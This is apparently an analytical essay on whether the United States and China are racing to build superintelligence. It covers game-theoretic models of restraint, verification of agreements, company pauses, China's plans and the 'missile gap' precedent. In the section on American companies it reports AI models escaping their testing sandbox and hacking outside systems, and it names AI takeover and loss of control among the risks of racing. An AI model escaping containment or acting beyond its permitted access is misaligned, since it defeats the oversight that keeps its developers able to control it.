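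Conitzer compares the second version to two tenants who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the house is flammable and one tenant lights candles, it will burn down whatever the other does, so the other may as well light some too. Conitzer finds it strange that two sensible people would end up like this, and suggests that they might do so out of habit. They used to light tiny, safe candles, and each still expects the other to light candles now that the shops sell only huge ones. In the same way, everyone may expect AI developers to keep pushing ahead because they did so when AI was weaker. A race that started this way would depend on an old expectation, though that expectation could still be hard to change.

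### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Nothing so far shows that the real danger is above either boundary. Katzke and Futerman expect such a powerful AI to be hard to control. Their reasons are part of a wider argument, which they call the "Manhattan Trap", that a country trying to win the race would have to get past three obstacles in turn: a war with its rivals, a loss of control over its own AI, and a concentration of power that could destroy its political system.

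They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. The country might keep its project secret, but the project would be enormous, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might be confident enough of winning that it saw no need to attack, but that would require a race so close that neither side had enough of a lead to take extra time for safety. Good security would keep foreign spies from stealing the work and erasing the country's lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to use force.

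Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two numbers, but those payoffs would not create a trust dilemma.) With the payoffs given here, a country does better by holding back if its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same.

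The argument is effective against advocates such as Aschenbrenner, who accept that superintelligence would overturn the military balance. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and they assume that mutual restraint is ten times as good as a mutual race. The third obstacle, the concentration of power, may also matter less to leaders than to citizens, because a president or party chief who expected to control the AI might see that concentration as a benefit.

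In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. These include a takeover by AI, misuse by the people who control it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Making AI do what its developers intend would directly address only the takeover, and racing would leave less time for that work. If AI improved twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before more powerful ones replaced them.

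This first step leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, since racing alone still brings 4 and mutual restraint only 3. Even if a mutual race would be terrible, restraint is not worthwhile unless racing alone also becomes less attractive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. An AI at "level 30" might allow a country to dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29, and a rival might stay close by stealing the leader's models. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

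This is true only in the strict sense that racing no longer does better in every case. With their revised numbers, a country gets 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not, and against a racing rival it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never does worse and sometimes does better, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Their case needs a further assumption, such as the extra benefits they expect from cooperation. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, restraint would be the better choice once the rival was more than 50 per cent likely to hold back.

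Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no real rival is certain to race no matter what, and they do not say whether a country should race against one that was. They also argue that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back. A one-off game with simultaneous choices leaves out this effect. If the effect is strong, the example at the start of this section understates the case for restraint, because holding back would itself raise *q*.

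One can also argue for a trust dilemma without mentioning catastrophe. Game theorists often call this dilemma a "stag hunt", after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think that AI competition looks like this. One country's use of an AI model doesn't leave less of it for others, and anyone can run the models that DeepSeek has released. In their version, the stag is partly the gains from trade and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and setting off an escalation. This describes ordinary AI products reasonably well, but it doesn't apply to a decisive strategic advantage, which two rivals cannot both have.

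### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say it would require countries to act against their own interests. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when this is true. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in a 2025 statement, but the paper gives its formulas in full, so anyone can check the results.

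In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, the loser gets 0; otherwise the loser gets some share of the benefits. In a catastrophe, both countries lose *C*, which can be much larger than the value of winning. If a racing country wins, it causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, and if a pausing country wins, it never does. The 15 per cent is based on surveys of experts. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

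In this model, one of the two countries always builds superintelligence in the end, even if both pause. A "pause" therefore means building it slowly and with complete safety. Many people would doubt that a pause could make it completely safe.

Suppose two equally capable countries are in a winner-takes-all contest where small differences in capability matter a great deal. Winning is worth 1, and *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. If both pause, each expects 0.5. If only one races, it wins about 82 per cent of the time, but its victory carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6, and below that both countries race. Similar arithmetic shows that a country should pause even against a racing rival once *C* is above about 8.9, so above that both pause. Between these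 values they face a trust dilemma, in which each should pause only if the other does.

The formulas give different boundaries under other assumptions:

| Two equally capable countries | Pausing is the best reply to a pause when *C* is above | Pausing is also the best reply to racing when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, capability matters a great deal | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefits | 0.8 | 5.9 |
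| Winner takes everything, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Sharing the benefits makes restraint easier, as it does in Tan's model. So does a larger role for luck, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Somebody always builds superintelligence in Roussel and colleagues' model, so the luck variable measures how hard it is to predict the winner, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

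Pausing can still require considerable trust in the middle range. If the loss from a catastrophe is 3, as in the example at the start of this section, the first row of the table describes a trust dilemma in which a country needs to be about 48 per cent sure that its rival will pause, compared with 11 per cent in the earlier example. The threshold is higher mainly because a second racer adds little danger here, raising the chance of catastrophe from about 12 per cent to 15 per cent.

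When one country is well ahead, a fourth possibility is that the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If the lead is twice the ground a country can gain by cutting safety, the leader wins 82 per cent of the time even when it pauses and its rival doesn't, so pausing is its best choice. The weaker country races unless its loss from a catastrophe would be more than about 3.9. The overall chance of catastrophe is only about 3 per cent, because the reckless country usually loses. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a large lead makes a race safer, provided the leader uses its lead to be careful.

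Roussel and colleagues think that the world is moving towards the conditions for a moratorium. They cite open letters by scientists, opinion polls, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. This evidence is weak, because polls do not show what a leader thinks and a government can sign a declaration without changing its plans. In a 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth put the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, which is evidence against their view.

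### Leaders who see the danger differently

These models use a single figure for the danger, but estimates differ. Among the heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". In the example at the start of this section, the prisoner's dilemma ends at exactly 10 per cent. These estimates also concern the danger from AI in general. A government deciding whether to race would need to know how much danger its own racing adds, which is even harder to estimate.

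If two governments disagree about the danger, the less worried one can start a race by itself. Suppose that Washington puts the dangers at 5 and 10 per cent, while Beijing puts them at 20 and 30. Washington then races whatever it expects Beijing to do. If Beijing realises this, it races too, even though it estimates that both countries would be far better off holding back. The same happens if the positions are reversed. A race can start even when both governments are worried, if each believes the other is complacent. Restraint therefore requires each government to fear the danger and to believe that the other fears it too.

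Neither country has a single opinion of the danger. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, described a split in China, citing a report in *The Economist* that Zhu Songchun, the head of a state-backed AGI programme, and Yin Hejun, the science and technology minister, opposed restraint. On the other side, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who led the state's expert committee on AI governance, had both warned that reckless development could threaten humanity. How worried China is in these games depends on which of these people its leaders listen to.

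### Companies with less to lose

A company may not share its country's payoffs. A state could find a catastrophe far worse than losing the race, but both may mean going out of business to a company that cares only about profit. Suppose a company values both outcomes at 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent with one racer and 30 per cent with two. Its payoff is then 0.8 for racing alone, 0.6 for mutual restraint, 0.35 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although two governments with the same estimates would be in a trust dilemma. Raising the danger from two racers to 40 per cent would be enough to stop a government, but the company would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

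Even so, companies might sometimes restrain themselves. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them to. In its model, each firm can change how fast it develops AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and can happen only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research.

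They find the same pattern as in the simpler games. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they focus on. If it is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, and if it is high, only pacing is. Firms are more likely to pace themselves if they care more about future profits, because a disaster would cost them more. Faster safety research also helps, but a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

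Fudenberg and Koh say their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. They note that pacing would be easier if companies considered the harm to everyone else, which their model leaves out. A government could make companies consider that harm through regulation or legal liability. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments already direct their companies, but in America the companies set much of the direction themselves.

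Governments have other interests too. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration also competes against domestic opponents, with a presidential election every four years, and may prefer a success now to safety later. A comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raises a more personal motive. A leader who hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing might see a fast race as the difference between dying and living almost for ever, and could value winning enough to accept a considerable risk.

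### What each side can check

In a trust dilemma, each country needs some evidence that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a promise could be enough, because no penalty for breaking it would match the stakes. They rely on verification instead, and argue that it need not be perfect, since each country needs only a certain level of confidence to hold back.

Verification can help even when the danger is low. In the first case, where the dangers are 5 and 10 per cent and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the countries might agree to hold back, with each ready to start racing if it catches the other cheating. A cheat then expects a payoff of 0.8 if the rival doesn't notice in time, but only 0.15 if the rival notices and joins the race. Keeping the agreement yields 0.6, so cheating is worse if the chance of detection is above about 31 per cent. This result depends on the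 rival finding out early enough to compete on equal terms.

A paper on using AI chips to enforce agreements, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion. It assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping an agreement, and that a race has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A country would then need odds of about 3 to 1 in its favour for breaking the agreement to make sense. The arithmetic works if defeat and catastrophe both count as 0 and keeping the agreement counts as 1, since a 75 per cent chance of winning times a 90 per cent chance of survival times a prize of 1.5 is just over 1. So an agreement can be stable even between governments that consider defeat as bad as catastrophe. But a government that expected superintelligence to bring it ten times what it has now would break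 the agreement with a much lower chance of winning.

Each country can now watch the other's largest computing sites by satellite, and its intelligence agencies can track the sites' electricity use. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) suggests adding outside auditors, checks built into chips and information about the movements of leading researchers.

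Countries cannot observe progress in algorithms the way they can observe large data centres. A small team can discover a more efficient training method without building anything a satellite could photograph. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that such discoveries, together with better hardware and ways to spread training over many sites, will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced AI without large data centres. Limits on computing sites may therefore work only temporarily.

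The abilities of a finished AI are also easy to hide for a while, and companies often use their best AI systems internally before releasing them. When Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their model, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its competitor responds. The same delay between countries would make the 31 per cent figure too optimistic, since a rival that discovered the cheating late would start the race behind.

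False alarms are dangerous too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a country that considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a very advanced AI there. They raise this as an objection to deterrence, under which countries would threaten to sabotage or attack each other's most advanced projects. The same false alarm could wreck an agreement based on verification by convincing a government willing to hold back that its rival had already started to race.

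## Whether the two countries are in fact racing

In most of these games, a country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. Each government therefore needs to judge accurately what the other is doing, and it helps to know what a racing government looks like.

### Signs of a government race

The 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" suggests the original project as a standard for judging whether the two countries are racing. The US Army ran that project in secret and spent about $2 billion on it. American and British officials tried to buy up the world's uranium so that nobody else could have it. The project also took risks that would have been hard to justify in peacetime. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, because a labour dispute had delayed the building intended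 for it outside the city.

A government racing to superintelligence should show some of these signs: secrecy, state direction, emergency spending, attempts to deny the rival what it needs, and a willingness to accept danger. No single sign proves that a government is racing. Companies keep secrets from their competitors, for example, and governments restrict exports of many things they are not racing to build.

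The Manhattan Project also shows that a country can race against a rival that isn't racing. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided against a large programme in 1942. American intelligence officers discovered this in late 1944, but the project continued.

### The United States government

The US government talks as if it were racing, but it still leaves private companies to decide what AI to build and how fast. The White House called its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and, as Arbel and Tokson note, compared the contest to the space race. The White House did not adopt the Commission's programme. According to Transformer, it planned to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of AI infrastructure, discourage states from regulating AI, and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

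This remained true after serious safety failures in 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a formal version of self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future laws.

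The administration may not be aiming at superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The United States could win that contest for customers without anyone building a superintelligence. But on the day of the accord, Trump ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. An analyst in Beijing who reads that America must lead in "Super Intelligence" can no longer easily tell whether the term means ordinary AI, such as a government chatbot, or a system powerful enough to disarm China.

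Spending looks more like an emergency effort, though most of the money is private. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American companies plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and energy. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year. These figures evidently use a narrower count than the $5 billion estimate for 2020. The growth rate is far above Wallace's threshold for an arms race, but his test applies to a country's whole military budget and requires a rival to be doing the same in response.

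For a time, the clearest sign of a race was the US attempt to deny China advanced chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to these chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer attributes the restrictions partly to a belief among officials that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

Trump kept some of these controls and loosened others. His administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to stay within the export limits. The decision displeased Washington's national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In December 2025 he allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. The US government still tries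 to keep China from getting extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology for printing the finest circuits. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) calls this the most potent US measure.

Rendall and colleagues take the sales of H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing, because a government that expected the first superintelligence to dominate the world would hardly sell its rival the main input for building it. The sales do make sense if the goal is market share.

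It is easier to find officials accepting danger. Besides Hegseth's memorandum, Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." On his first day in office, Trump revoked an order by Biden that had required AI companies to report basic safety information. Sacks defended the decision by pointing to DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and complaining that Biden had burdened American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But DeepSeek released R1 that same day, so the model can hardly have caused the decision. Rivalry with China in general may still have played a part, but an official's stated reason is weak evidence that a race is reckless, because the official might have wanted to drop the rules anyway.

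### American companies that slowed down

The companies set the pace, so their conduct matters at least as much as the government's, and two of the leading ones slowed down in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox (a closed testing environment), as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

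In September, Sam Altman discussed with his staff whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later that month, after another model escape, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models without waiting for its rivals. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the end of the pause to 1 October.

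Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the company's security against theft. No incident prompted the delay. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because, he said, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

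Six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of such a lead over China, but the delay probably sets Anthropic back by much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research and development continue during the delay.

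Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

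These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, since both companies slowed down before their rivals had agreed to do the same. But neither gave up much, and OpenAI acted only after its models had escaped. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

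Amodei still makes the pace of AI development depend on China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would require slowing development for many years, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause first, partly to show China that America was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless.

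### China's government and companies

In 2017 China's State Council announced an ambitious goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Neither that goal nor the AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, mentions superintelligence. The initiative concentrates on spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan that the government released in March 2026 includes a line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", and does not suggest a machine that changes everything in the way "AGI" does.

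The central government has also not tried to pool the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. China has relatively little computing power to pool. Kahl estimates that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of global AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 per cent. In an interview two months earlier, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he gave 75 and 15 per cent, so by his estimates American companies have five to seven times as much as Chinese ones. He also said that China's best domestic chips were only 60 to 70 per cent as good as those Nvidia was making in 2022.

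The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. Kahl estimated in November 2025 that it had shrunk from one or two years to about six months. A year later, Amodei put it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which does not suggest that it has closed further. These are rough estimates, and Amodei runs one of the companies in the comparison. Both estimates are also for the best models. For ordinary work such as summarising documents or writing routine code, Kahl already considered the difference marginal in January 2026.

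China can stay this close with so few chips partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. One shortcut is distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A country that does this benefits from its rival's haste without having to race. The strategy would fail only if the leader gained a decisive advantage before the follower could catch up. The Lowy Institute thinks Chinese laboratories could probably follow an American superintelligence closely unless its advantage were immediate.

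Several Chinese companies do want to lead. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial superintelligence the final goal. Transformer observes that these companies invest far less than their American competitors, and contrasts the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Zhipu is a start-up. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. American companies are still spending more, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres.

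Chinese leaders also speak about the dangers of AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Three months later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But such statements are easy to make, and the Communist Party counts political speech it does not like among the risks of AI, so they do not show that China's leaders fear losing control of a superintelligence.

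Kahl concludes that the two countries are running different races. Besides the race to build the most advanced models, he counts contests to spread AI through the economy, to get other countries to use it, and to adopt it in government, along with a race to the bottom that both should avoid. The United States leads in building models, but he thinks the two are much closer, or China is ahead, in almost all the others. He considers China especially strong at building AI into robots and factories. He expects an "asymmetric" balance, in which each country leads in different areas and neither wins outright. The two would then compete intensely without both hurrying towards the same milestone.

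### Whether China could be hiding its plans

Most of this evidence comes from public documents and speeches, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not obviously seem to be racing in public. A government with a secret superintelligence project might publish exactly the same plans about factories and economic growth. But the project would still need chips, and China has such a small share of the world's computing power that it would probably have to take much of that share from companies that need it, and they would notice.

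A more serious worry is that China's intentions could also change. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, attributes China's emphasis on applications to its strengths in industry, data and mid-level talent. She thinks it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, China's apparent restraint comes partly from a shortage of chips and capital, and better chips could weaken that restraint. The H200 sales, though a sign that America is not racing, would then make it easier for China to start.

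Growing secrecy would be one sign that China's intentions had changed. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy or controls on technology like those of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still release open models. The Lowy Institute credits these models with winning the companies customers abroad, including some American technology companies. A country trying to reach superintelligence first would probably not give away its best work. If Beijing stopped its companies from releasing open models or began pooling their chips, that would be strong evidence of a race.

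### "The most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to gain lasting global dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he describes this idea as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the two countries compete.

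The evidence on who promoted the story comes largely from a paper he wrote with three colleagues, one of whom summarised it for Transformer. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI in 2017, warning American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

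Military suppliers also benefited. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. His company won a $249 million contract with the Department of Defense in 2022. Palantir, a software company whose chief executive issued similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the new president that America "Must Win the AI War".

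Companies and investors also used the story to argue against regulation. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which has raised over $100 million to back candidates who support the industry and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

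Commercial interest explains why the story spread, but does not show that it is false. Some people also promoted it because they feared AGI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research organisations whose work appears to have shaped Biden's policy. (It is now called Coefficient Giving and is Transformer's main funder.) The story also did not begin entirely in America, since the alarm followed China's announcement in 2017.

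People use the race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic says that America must restrict chip exports to stay ahead of China, while Nvidia says that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. If belief in the race can support either policy, it cannot by itself force the government to adopt one. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) likewise finds many ways to challenge the related comparison with the Cold War.

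### How the "missile gap" turned a mistake into a build-up

A false belief can still start a race, as one did in the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later boasted that his country was producing missiles like sausages. American intelligence had few ways to check, and in 1958 it estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Journalists and politicians began to warn of a "missile gap".

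President Eisenhower was sceptical. His U-2 spy planes had found hardly any missile sites, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he was unwilling to reveal secret flights to win an argument. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency. In September 1961, American analysts used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and America had more.

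Kennedy had already sped up the American programme, and his administration eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which was behind, built up its forces and overtook the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles around the end of the 1960s. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

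By the end of 1961, Kennedy's officials knew that the missile gap was imaginary, but they kept building missiles. Kennedy had promised to strengthen America's defences, and the air force wanted many more missiles than it got. A race that began with a mistake about China could also continue after the mistake was discovered, especially once companies had built the data centres and needed to pay for them.

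Khrushchev encouraged the false belief in a missile gap, whereas China's plans, taken at face value, contradict the idea of a race to superintelligence. That should make the error easier to avoid this time. But satellites settled the missile gap question within about a year by counting launchers, and advances in algorithms are much harder to count.

Belief in a race may already be helping to create one. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* says that American controls and China's reactions are producing a "snowball effect", in which harsher measures against Chinese AI lead Beijing to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very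 hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark from one meeting, but it shows how the belief could weaken the people on the other side who want restraint.

### What a race would risk

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues start from the judgement that China does not yet seem bent on racing. They therefore think that by racing, America would provoke a contest it could avoid and expose itself to three dangers.

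The simplest argument against racing is that America could lose. At most one country can win, and a government that starts a race because it fears Chinese dominance may make that dominance more likely.

A race could also lead to war. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so each side might enter a war believing that it would win. Fear of a sudden leap could also provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman warn about. Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely such an attack is, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because both countries have nuclear weapons. Leaders' disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also make them careless about losing control.

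They consider loss of control the one new danger, and potentially far worse than the others. Racing would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to do that research together. It would also encourage secrecy, so fewer people could examine what the laboratories were doing.

They suggest that the United States should share what it learns about controlling AI, even without an agreement, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, America shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging but inexact, because a method that makes AI obey its developers more reliably also makes it more useful to them, while a permissive action link does not make a bomb more powerful. A government that still feared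 losing the race might keep such a method to itself.

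## How stress can push leaders towards escalation

Even calm leaders find it hard to judge whether a rival is racing, and leaders may have to do so when they are frightened, tired and short of time. News that the rival was about to build superintelligence could make them all three at once. At worst, they might attack a rival that was willing to hold back.

### What acute stress is

Acute stress combines high stakes, little time and doubt about being able to cope, and the doubt makes stress depend on the person. In *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman treated stress as a judgement that a situation demands more than one can manage. The same intelligence report might therefore overwhelm a new president and leave an experienced one calm.

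Time pressure and fatigue often come with stress but affect judgement differently. Time pressure alone does not seem to make people reckless. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann found in *Tempus Fugit* (2013) that hurried people took fewer risks than others when choosing between possible losses, and about as many when choosing between possible gains. Fatigue mainly harms flexibility. Harrison and Horne concluded in a 2000 review of research on sleep loss that tired people can still follow familiar rules but struggle to revise a plan when something unexpected happens.

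Fear and anger can have opposite effects. In the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) ran an experiment on 973 Americans, prompting some to feel afraid and others angry. The frightened people gave higher estimates of the risk of terrorism and planned more precautions, while the angry people gave lower estimates and planned fewer. Anger was also associated with more support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, and fear with more support for building ties with Muslim countries.

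This suggests that an angry leader is more dangerous than a frightened one, though fear could also lead to escalation. Precautions against terrorism are mostly harmless to others, but a frightened leader might see an attack on a rival's data centres as a precaution.

### What stress does to judgement

People consider fewer options under stress. Giora Keinan (1987) had 101 students solve problems on a computer and threatened some of the students with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the alternatives, and they looked in a less orderly way. Keinan set no deadline, so a lack of time does not explain the difference.

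Stress also makes people rely on habit. Schwabe and Wolf (2009) taught participants to get chocolate milk with one response and orange juice with another, then fed them one of these flavours until they had had enough. Relaxed participants stopped choosing that flavour, but participants who had just been through a stressful test kept choosing it. Foreign policy is very different from a habit of this kind, but a government that has answered every Chinese advance with new restrictions might do so again under stress, even when restrictions no longer serve its purpose.

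Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that something similar happens to whole organisations under threat, and called it "threat rigidity". People take in less information and fall back on what they already believe, groups press their members to agree, and senior leaders take more control. This response can help against a familiar danger, because the usual remedy is probably the right one, but it is harmful when the situation is new, as it would be if a rival built superintelligence.

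Their paper synthesized earlier research, so it offered a hypothesis more than a test. Gladstein and Reilly (1985) tested the hypothesis on business students in a week-long management game and found support for only half of it. Threatened groups used less information, but they did not concentrate control in fewer hands.

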